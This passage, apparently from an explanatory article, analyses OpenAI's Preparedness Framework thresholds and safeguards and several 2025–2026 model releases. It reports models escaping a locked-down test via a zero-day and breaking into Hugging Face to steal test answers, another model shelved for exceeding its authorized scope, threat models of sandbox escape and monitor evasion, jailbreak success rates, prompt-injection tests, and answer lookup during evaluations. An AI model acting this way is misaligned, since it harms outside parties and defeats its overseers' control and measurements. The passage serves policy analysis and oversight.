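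But the levels were too coarse to show how close a model was to high. In both system cards, OpenAI tested hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text:

| Difficulty of challenge | Solved by GPT-4o | Solved by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 19% | 61% |
| University | 0% | 21% |
| Professional | 1% | 21% |

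The scores are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI gave o3-mini slightly more attempts and twice as many rounds of tool use, and had revised some of the challenges. Even so, o3-mini was clearly much better. OpenAI rated both models low, so the ratings alone did not show the improvement.

Scores like these remain available. For major releases, OpenAI still promises to publish the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations for each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model, although it may redact or summarize them. But readers have lost a simple way to interpret the results. The web page for the o3-mini card showed the four ratings next to the full scale and both release rules, so someone with no knowledge of virology could see where the model stood. Readers must now infer from the test scores how far below High a model is, without knowing OpenAI's indicative thresholds.

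For the categories that OpenAI still tracks, the public has therefore lost a convenient summary and an early warning, but still has most of the underlying evidence. The loss is greater for persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the whole category. Mowshowitz objected much more strongly to that decision, arguing that a sufficiently persuasive model could do harm and persuade people not to reverse it.

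Dropping the medium level also changed how OpenAI describes a model that is safe enough to release. Under the old rule, safeguards had to bring the rating down to medium. A High rating now describes only what the model can do, so safeguards don't lower it. OpenAI may release the model if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Mowshowitz called this a large retreat from the earlier commitments, but thought that in practice it required mostly the same thing as bringing the risk down to medium. He doubted that OpenAI's safeguards could meet either standard.

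The old rule was less exact than it sounds, because the post-mitigation rating already depended on judgement about the safeguards, as the decision to release a High model does now. The released version of o3-mini, for example, reliably refused the long questions about biological threats, so its test results alone would have made it look harmless. The Safety Advisory Group still rated it medium, the same as before mitigation, as a precaution. That was sensible, since a jailbreak might have got around the refusals.

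### Does Tier 1 bring medium back?

OpenAI introduced a lower level again in May 2026, as Tier 1 of its Frontier Governance Framework. In CBRN, OpenAI places a model in Tier 1 if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or if it "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". The first part corresponds to the old low level, and the second resembles the old medium:

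| What the model can do | Level in 2023 | Tier in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add little to textbooks and search engines | Low | Tier 1 |
| Meaningfully help experts create a known threat | Medium | Tier 1, by the most natural reading |
| Meaningfully help people with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat | High | Tier 2 |
| Enable an expert to develop a new threat that is not highly dangerous | High | No clear tier |
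| Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Make a biological threat from start to finish through connected equipment | Critical | Tier 3 |

Tier 1 therefore combines low and medium, though the wording doesn't match exactly. In 2023, a medium model was one that gave experts "meaningfully improved assistance", which sounds like more than "minor uplift". But a model that greatly helps experts with a known threat still doesn't meet the definition of Tier 2, which concerns novices, so it falls in Tier 1 unless the threat is new and highly dangerous. On this reading, Tier 1 would include both o3-mini and a model no more useful than a textbook. The tiers thus don't restore the early warning that Mowshowitz missed, because a model can go from the textbook's level to o3-mini's without changing tier.

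The fourth row of the table shows a gap that already existed in the 2025 thresholds. In 2023, a model that enabled an expert to develop a weak new threat was rated high, and OpenAI could not release it without reducing the risk. The definitions of High and Tier 2 do not mention such a model, and it does not meet those of Critical or Tier 3. No threshold now requires OpenAI to restrict it, though OpenAI could still decide to do so after weighing all the evidence.

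In cybersecurity, Tier 1 covers models that match public resources and models that give "material technical assistance" to attackers using known methods. This includes most of what low and medium covered, but omits the example of doubling an attacker's speed. The boundary between Tier 1 and Tier 2 may also be slightly lower than the old one between medium and high. To be rated high in 2023, a model had to find valuable flaws in hardened targets or attack such targets, whereas a model can reach Tier 2 by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" ones. Some models that were near the top of medium might now be in Tier 2. Mowshowitz, commenting on the same wording in the 2025 framework, thought the cyber thresholds were essentially unchanged.

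The loss-of-control tiers are much less like the old autonomy levels. A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, which is close to the old medium, and no tier covers the single-step actions that OpenAI used to rate low. A Tier 2 model must work roughly as well as a human expert on long tasks and, unlike in the 2023 levels, must also be able to evade detection reliably, even when monitors read its reasoning. A very capable model that never learned to hide its behaviour might therefore not reach Tier 2, although it could have been rated high in 2023. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

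## What must happen when a model crosses a threshold?

Once a model reaches High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. When OpenAI wrote these conditions in April 2025, it believed that none of its models could yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, but by September 2026 it had models at both levels.

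### Conditions at High and Critical

The specific requirements differ by category:

| Category | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard for safeguards and security |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | The same halt |
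| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same halt |

The security controls protect the model against theft, for example by limiting which employees can access it and monitoring systems around the clock. OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, only for cybersecurity. This is because a model that is good at hacking might break out of its sandbox or get around the monitoring, and OpenAI could then be unable to track every other risk.

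The halt clause sets no minimum length. The halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards and security a Critical model needs, and OpenAI must then meet that standard to continue. No such standard existed in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

### What goes into a Safeguards Report

OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report to show that its safeguards are good enough. Staff first identify the plausible ways a particular release could lead to severe harm. They match each one with safeguards, give evidence of how well these work, note any weaknesses in that evidence, and assess the remaining risk.

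Suppose a terrorist might use a model to correct mistakes in producing a pathogen. OpenAI could argue that the model refuses such requests and withstands jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch the terrorist in time, or that only trustworthy people can use the model for this kind of work. Evidence might include how often red-teamers get past the refusals, how quickly OpenAI fixes a known jailbreak, or how many accounts a banned user could open without detection.

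For harm by a misaligned model, OpenAI lists five possible arguments:

- The model can't carry out the harmful task by itself.
- It has good values and applies them in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People or other AI systems would detect and stop the harmful action.
- The sandbox denies it the access it would need.

One good argument is enough for each route to harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI never specifies how certain the argument has to be. It also doubts that tests of a model's behaviour can give strong evidence of good values, because a model hiding its aims could behave well in every test and cause a catastrophe only rarely after release. Arguments based on oversight and sandboxing are better in this respect because they don't assume that the model has good values, but they depend on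 how well OpenAI builds and runs those systems.

### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

The group has little independent power. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. The commentary predicted that none of these bodies would object to what leadership wanted, and that any objection would fail.

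Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the board and the committee in September 2026. Raj quotes him in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* as saying that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment makes the committee less likely to defer, but gives it no new powers.

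It is less clear who does the work that these bodies review. OpenAI denies the *Financial Times* report that it disbanded its Preparedness team in July. In a reply printed in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, separate people are responsible for these areas, but the accounts differ on whether the team still exists.

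### When a rival releases a comparable model

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. For example, if a company published the weights of a model that could automate cyberattacks, criminals could use that model instead, so blocking the same requests on OpenAI's models would prevent less harm.

OpenAI may lower its own requirements only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

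These conditions offer some protection against a race to the bottom. If two companies both followed the clause, they couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain stricter than the other. A rival with no such policy could still lead OpenAI to lower its standards a long way, as long as OpenAI judged that the overall risk would not rise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the clause, mainly because the clause commits OpenAI to being open about a change, but expresses doubt that the company would stay stricter than its rivals.

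A rival's release can also influence OpenAI's decisions about safeguards without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require a separate announcement when this affects the group's judgment.

### What the other developers require

Anthropic's policy also rests on the company's own judgement, but the timing differs. OpenAI's main check comes before a release, when the company can still hold the model back.

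Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports cover all its publicly released models together, so they can include risks that build up across several models. This scope is useful for findings like Anthropic's about its AI research threshold, which a review of only its newest released model could have missed.

OpenAI promises to begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Like Google DeepMind's early-warning tests, this is meant to leave time to prepare. OpenAI cites its preparations for High capability in biology in June 2025 as an example.

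### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past cyberattacks that caused severe harm all required three skills: finding advanced vulnerabilities, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. OpenAI had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

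After the new model passed the tests, OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Passing did not prove High capability, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice the attack and stop it. The predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, although it scored 87% on CVE-Bench, the test for that skill, compared with 90% for the new model. A small gain in measured ability can therefore greatly change what OpenAI has to do.

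OpenAI's safeguards against misuse included training the model to refuse, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed OpenAI had not put the required protections against misalignment in place. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and argued that these protections were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to act independently over extended periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex did not have.

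The text gives each side some support. The requirements for High in cybersecurity include safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no further condition. But the accompanying risk description says that a model could undermine OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when the new version came out, had already noted that the text was unclear and that the requirement might depend on autonomy. OpenAI evidently did not invent the ambiguity to defend this release, but it had ten months to remove it.

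The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have had to argue that the model was safe from misalignment, and one of the arguments the framework accepts is that a model can't act autonomously. OpenAI could have made the same claim in a Safeguards Report, and would then have had to set out its evidence for the Safety Advisory Group and admit the limitations.

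That evidence was fairly weak. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and expert judgement, and admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but skipped the misalignment safeguards because the model had not demonstrated autonomy. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards.

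The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The question became much more urgent in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a locked-down environment by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity.

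Nolan (2026) wrote in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* that the models had reportedly acted independently for days. If so, OpenAI could hardly repeat its argument about autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards against misalignment were.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company later said that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. If that is right, OpenAI had adequate protections but was not using them where it was testing its most capable model. The framework allows this gap because, at High, it requires misalignment safeguards only for "large-scale internal deployment". It doesn't define that term,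 and OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment.

Johnston and other critics also thought that the models had reached Critical, which would have triggered the halt clause. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many critical systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given a general goal. The second seems closer to what happened. Johnston granted that OpenAI could dispute whether the models met the first test, which requires zero-days "of all severity levels", because it is unclear whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. On 7 August it repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and did not separately mention the unreleased model.

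### Did OpenAI halt the development of Astra?

Astra was not involved in the attack, but it became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The 1 September announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, gives most of the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
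| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical; paused Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security controls |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began the release |

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not stop all of it. Whether this satisfied the halt clause depends on when OpenAI had "specified" its Critical standard, which the framework doesn't require it to publish. OpenAI introduced stricter controls on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, and restarted the large run only once new safety and security requirements were in place. If those internal requirements amounted to a Critical standard, OpenAI may have complied.

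There are good reasons to doubt this. OpenAI's standard was apparently unfinished in August, when it continued some of its work while still deciding how strict the requirements for the larger runs should be. *Path to Astra* describes many safeguards but does not state how well each must work. The framework's appendix gives detailed examples only for High.

OpenAI also resumed the large run four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. It had applied the rules for High to GPT-5.3-Codex as soon as it could not rule that level out. By the same reasoning, the halt clause would have applied to Astra from 7 August at the latest.

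In the meantime, OpenAI had neither rewritten the clause nor published the update it expected to make before any model reached Critical. *Path to Astra* never mentions the clause. It says only that a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release", which matches the framework's general rule for Critical models but omits the stricter instruction to halt until a standard exists. OpenAI therefore seems to have reinterpreted the clause as a duty to pause any work that was not yet safe enough. Since its internal requirements are not public, outsiders cannot rule out that it met the original wording.

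The reinterpretation has some merit, because training is also how OpenAI makes a model refuse dangerous requests and respect restrictions. Stopping all development could leave a dangerous model without the training that would make it safer, while a partial pause lets that training continue. But OpenAI could have made this argument openly and changed the clause before relying on a looser reading of it.

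### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra covered misuse by attackers and harmful actions by the model itself. Safeguards were clearly needed, because in expert-led assessments Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to execute commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to move from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

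On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has defences besides refusals, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. The figure still shows why a refusal rate alone can't establish that the risk is low enough.

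To test for misalignment, OpenAI imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack by giving models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and placing tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about a known failure, but the commentary's objection that models may behave well only when tested could apply here too. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a released Astra model mid-task.

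OpenAI mainly limited what users could do with Astra, and only briefly limited who could use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever "broadly deployed". Selected organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could initially use its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also obstruct some defenders.

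In November, OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these were previously unknown. The main protection is limiting access to trusted users, since refusing to write exploits would defeat the model's purpose. OpenAI gave it to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend it to everyone approved for its programme for advanced security work. Because the old medium ceiling is gone, OpenAI can release even a Critical model if it is satisfied with the safeguards.

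### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI has also held back a model. It named GPT-6.1 Astra in its November account of how it manages risk as an example of a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in September that OpenAI shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

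That reason concerns the model's behaviour rather than its abilities, but it fits the framework. If GPT-6.1 Astra is about as capable as its predecessor, which seems likely, OpenAI has to show that the model won't cause severe harm on its own initiative. A model that exceeds its instructions undermines two of the five arguments OpenAI could use to show this, that the model has good values and that it reliably obeys. OpenAI would have to rely more on monitoring and sandboxing, and the July attack showed how both could fail.

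On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework and published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which cites the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. The company does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by the beginning of December. It continued to use the Critical rating for GPT-6 Cyber in November.

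OpenAI's practice has nevertheless moved beyond the 2025 text. The company now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring system samples every token, a small unit of text that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin estimates that it requires roughly 20% additional computing. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access.

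OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would be modelled on safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. It does not say whether this will be part of the new Preparedness Framework. If it is, the written rules would apply during the training of every frontier model, not only after one has reached Critical.

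### How binding are the rules?

The wording of the 2025 framework does not guarantee any particular safeguard. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but it decides what is sufficient, and the safeguards in the appendix are only examples. The framework's procedure allows the chief executive to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, accept the remaining risk and release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that the standard for High is so vague that it is almost meaningless.

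This is right about the wording, but a fixed list of safeguards would also have problems. A rule written in April 2025 that required a certain kind of refusal training might have done nothing to stop the Hugging Face attack, which involved models that were being tested without adequate monitoring. OpenAI needs room to respond to threats it did not foresee, but it could still commit itself to more. For instance, it could publish in advance how often red-teamers may succeed before it has to delay a release.

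The framework also seems to have influenced OpenAI's actions, even where it left the company a choice. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, limited access to its cyber abilities and explained these decisions in the framework's terms. Some of this may have had other causes, since any company whose models had just attacked another business would be under pressure to act. But the published thresholds gave critics a definite standard for judging OpenAI's conduct, as in the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and the halt clause.

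California's act, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Penalties can reach millions of dollars. In February, Nolan therefore described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding, but in July called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. Both descriptions are partly true, because a company chooses most of its commitments but is then legally required to keep them. Since May, however, OpenAI has used its separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with the act. That may make it harder to argue that a breach of the Preparedness Framework, including its halt clause, is a breach of the law.

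OpenAI has begun to call for rules that would also bind its competitors. The Greek site InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common capability limits. Each company would have to prove that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a limit. OpenAI said that it had paused training even though this weakened its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. The proposal would address that problem only if someone could check the proof, and it does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play.

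## What did the evaluation of deep research find?

OpenAI rated deep research medium in cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, the first time one of its models had reached medium in all four. Deep research is an agent in ChatGPT that searches the web, usually for 5 to 30 minutes, and writes a report with citations. OpenAI published the test results 23 days after the first users got access.

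### Release before the system card

OpenAI released deep research on 2 February 2025 to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month and could submit up to 100 requests. Its announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), included high scores on public benchmarks but no results from tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI wrote that it would monitor the release, carry out "even more rigorous testing", and open the product to Plus subscribers in about a month if the safety checks went well.

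Critics objected at once to the missing system card. In *We're in Deep Research*, Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had published a card for o3-mini, then two days later released a product based on the full o3 without one. He thought this went against the spirit of developers' promises at the White House and in Seoul to publish safety information about significant new models. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, could not tell from the announcement whether the company had done any red-teaming or only automated tests. Brundage supported gradual release, but did not think a high price made safety information unnecessary.

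In a note added to the announcement on 3 February, OpenAI said it had run safety tests, Preparedness Framework evaluations and governance reviews on the early version of o3 behind deep research, and had rated it medium risk. It had also tested for extra risks from browsing. OpenAI promised a system card when Plus subscribers got access, and sent Mowshowitz the same statement as its formal reply. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI runs its framework tests even before a limited release, but believed it had to publish safety information only when a new model reached Plus users, free users or software developers.

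The reply addressed whether OpenAI had tested the model, though outsiders still could not check the results. Its case for making an exception for Pro subscribers was less convincing. A cap of 100 requests makes it hard to run a mass propaganda campaign, but someone who wants help with a pathogen may need only one account. Biology was also the area where OpenAI's models were closest to high risk. Mowshowitz thought the product was probably safe, partly because it was slow and had limited capacity. He was more worried about what OpenAI would do under greater competitive pressure.

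On 25 February, OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) and opened deep research to Plus subscribers. Willison (2025) noted that day, in *Deep research System Card*, that Plus subscribers paid $20 a month and got 10 requests, while the Pro allowance rose to 120. OpenAI repeated in the card that it had completed evaluations under the framework before the Pro release, and said it had since done more human probing and automated testing of selected risks. It did not date the individual tests, so readers can't tell which results the Safety Advisory Group had seen before the Pro release.

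### More than o3 with a search tool

OpenAI made deep research by training an early version of o3 further on browsing tasks, using reinforcement learning. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as "an extremely simple agent", an o3 model that can browse the web and run Python code. This is roughly what a user sees, but it leaves out the further training.

Some of the training tasks had a known answer that a computer could check, while others were open-ended and came with a grading rubric. A separate reasoning model graded each response against the answer or rubric, and the grades guided the training. The deep research model learned from these tasks to search, click, scroll, read files, calculate in Python and combine material from many websites, and to change course when a search returned something unexpected. OpenAI added safety training, partly with data it had used for o1 and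 partly with new examples about browsing.

Deep research therefore had its own weights. OpenAI did not release o3 itself until April 2025, with a separate system card, so the February evaluation was not a retest of a released model with a search tool added. It gave the public the first Preparedness Framework results for a model based on the full o3 rather than the smaller o3-mini.

The scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI mainly compared deep research with GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, not with the same version of o3 before the browsing training. When deep research does better than o1, the cause could be a stronger starting model, the extra training, the tools or the scaffold. OpenAI did isolate the effect of live web access by running many tests both with and without it.

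OpenAI also tested two variants of the model. The pre-mitigation variant, kept for research, had different final training and lacked the safety training added for release. The post-mitigation variant was the model that users received. OpenAI adapted the scaffold to the kind of test, for example to let the model work through a long programming task. The product also included a version of o3-mini that summarized deep research's reasoning for users, and OpenAI ran its standard content tests on that model separately.

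### The first medium rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI tested deep research's hacking ability on more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges, a kind of test it had also given GPT-4o and o3-mini. The model worked in a version of Linux with common attack tools already installed. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model found the hidden text in at least one of 12 attempts.

Without browsing, the released model solved 47% of the professional challenges, compared with 21% for o3-mini. That was enough for a medium rating. With browsing, it solved 70%, still below OpenAI's unpublished threshold for high.

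| Difficulty | 12 attempts, no browsing | 12 attempts, browsing | One attempt, browsing | One attempt, browsing, without runs that found hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| University | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The model failed on some professional challenges however often it tried. If each one had offered the same 29.6% chance of success on every attempt, 12 independent attempts would have solved

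1 − (1 − 0.296)¹² ≈ 98.5%

of them. The actual figure of 70% suggests that the model solved some challenges quite reliably and others almost never.

These scores don't directly measure whether deep research met the definition of medium, which depended on how much more productive a model made skilled attackers. OpenAI reported no test of this with deep research. A capture-the-flag challenge also comes with a hint and a guarantee that there is a flaw to find, whereas real attackers must pick out the important weaknesses, combine several of them and avoid detection. OpenAI acknowledged these limits and planned to build a simulated network in which a model could attempt a whole operation. It concluded that releasing deep research posed no significant risk to the general public.

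### When the model can look up the answers

The challenges and many of their solutions were public. In many runs with browsing, deep research found crucial steps or even the hidden text itself in a published account of the same challenge. Researchers call it contamination when a model gets a high score this way, without showing the ability the test is meant to measure.

Developers usually guard against contamination by keeping test questions out of the training data, but a model with a browser can still find the answers during the test. It may also come across a partial solution or a challenge's source code without looking for it, which makes cheating hard to separate from ordinary research. OpenAI did not count reading an account of a different challenge as contamination, since a person could learn from that too.

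When OpenAI removed the contaminated runs, the success rate on a single attempt fell by almost a third for university challenges and by two fifths for professional ones. The remaining results with browsing were within the margin of error of those without it. OpenAI concluded that web access might not have meaningfully improved the model's hacking ability.

This conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. Removing runs after the fact changes the mix of challenges, because the model can only find hints for those that someone has written about. The filter also excludes help that matters in practice, since criminals often attack known flaws that a victim has not yet fixed, and a published account of how to exploit such a flaw is useful to them. OpenAI's analysis is therefore better evidence about new problems than about everything an attacker might do with a browser.

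Contamination did not change the rating, however. The model reached medium without web access and stayed below high even when OpenAI counted the contaminated runs.

Other tests showed little sign that the model was finding leaked answers online. Browsing raised its score by only 2 percentage points on BioLP-Bench, a published test about laboratory protocols, and by 3 points on a published set of questions about hazardous biology. On an unpublished set of virology questions, browsing helped legitimately, because the model could find useful information online but not the answers. OpenAI had also noticed leaked answers before the launch, and blocked several websites when it ran GAIA, a public benchmark of questions that require research.

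OpenAI planned to block more sites that contain answers and to write more tests that it would never publish. Unpublished tests keep the model from finding the answers online, but outsiders can't examine the questions or repeat the evaluation.

### "On the cusp" in biology

OpenAI gave deep research a medium rating for CBRN because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Its results on laboratory knowledge were uneven:

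| Test | Deep research | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting faulty laboratory procedures, open answers | 28% with browsing, 27% without | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the experts' consensus |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, multiple choice | 72% with browsing, 68% without | 63% at the 80th percentile of PhD experts, 80% for the consensus |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | With browsing: 62% before mitigation, 55% after | Above the human average |

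The model did much better, relative to experts, when it could choose from a list of answers than when it had to work out for itself what had gone wrong. A beginner in a laboratory has no such list, so the test without one is probably closer to the help they would need.

OpenAI also asked the models long questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. Without browsing, the pre-mitigation model scored above 20% at each stage. The released model reliably refused to answer and scored zero on the physical steps.

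In the card, OpenAI warned that several tests showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Gaining that ability would make them high risk, and OpenAI expected this to happen soon. Willison called the passage "slightly unsettling".

The argument that deep research had not reached high risk rested partly on experts who had seen the results and used the model for a limited time. They judged that the average novice would not be "fully enabled" to create a biological threat. But the definition of high required only meaningful help, which a model can give without making a novice fully able to create such a threat. The experts' judgement therefore did not rule out a high rating. OpenAI also reported no trial in which novices used deep research in a laboratory.

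The warning came true within five months, at least by OpenAI's own standards, when OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution in July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the product as a model in the same family as o3 that combines the strengths of deep research and Operator.

The evidence about new kinds of biological threat was clearer. Specialists from the company Signature Science found the pre-mitigation model meaningfully better than o1 at connecting separate areas of biology. In 31 design scenarios, none of its work reached high or critical risk, and none of its answers was both novel and technically feasible.

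Deep research also correctly answered 74% of a set of expert questions about radiological and nuclear threats, the best result of any model tested. OpenAI still believed the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop radiological or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI had used no classified information and so could not test every step.

### Coding without open-ended research

The autonomy rating depended mainly on programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software problems, deep research solved 68%, about 20 percentage points more than o1. OpenAI concluded that deep research could competently carry out well-specified coding tasks, which was part of the definition of medium.

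A high rating required open-ended machine-learning research. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions, deep research earned at least a bronze medal in only 11%. It came closer to research work in another test, where models had to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI employees. It did better than any earlier model on that test, beating o1 by about 30 points.

Web access made little difference in this category. The scores on SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench were the same with and without browsing, and the model did slightly worse with browsing on some freelance programming tasks. Most of the improvement over o1 on these tasks must therefore have come from something else.

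OpenAI never turned browsing on for the test based on employees' code changes, because the model might have leaked internal code onto the internet. It also left browsing off in two persuasion games that needed no outside information. In these cases, it tested the released model but not the full product.

### Risks that came with the browser

A model that reads web pages can encounter instructions written to mislead it, which is called prompt injection. For example, someone might hide a command on a page telling the model to ignore the user's question and recommend a certain shop. Prompt injection was not one of the four framework categories, but OpenAI could not have assessed this risk properly without giving the model pages to read.

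OpenAI tested five attacks, including commands to advertise a website, translate a text or output the word "hacked". It tried each of them in text-only and multimodal versions. Adding up the five attacks gives the following totals:

| Type of test | Successful attacks before mitigation | Successful attacks after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 30 of 986 (3.0%) | 1 of 985 (0.1%) |
| Multimodal | 18 of 161 (11.2%) | 1 of 181 (0.6%) |

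Before mitigation, the most successful attack was a multimodal one meant to make the model include a random location in its answer. Its success rate fell from 18.5% to 2.6% after mitigation.

The improvement is large, but the multimodal samples were small. One attack failed 35 times in a row, but its true success rate could still be about 8%. OpenAI also expected some real attackers to use more advanced methods than those it tested.

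All five attacks tried to change the model's answer. OpenAI also worried that an attacker might steal private information, for instance by getting the model to open a web address containing a user's password. It dealt with this partly outside the model, by preventing deep research from constructing web addresses or visiting arbitrary ones. This protection is part of the product, so a developer who put the same weights into different software would not automatically get it.

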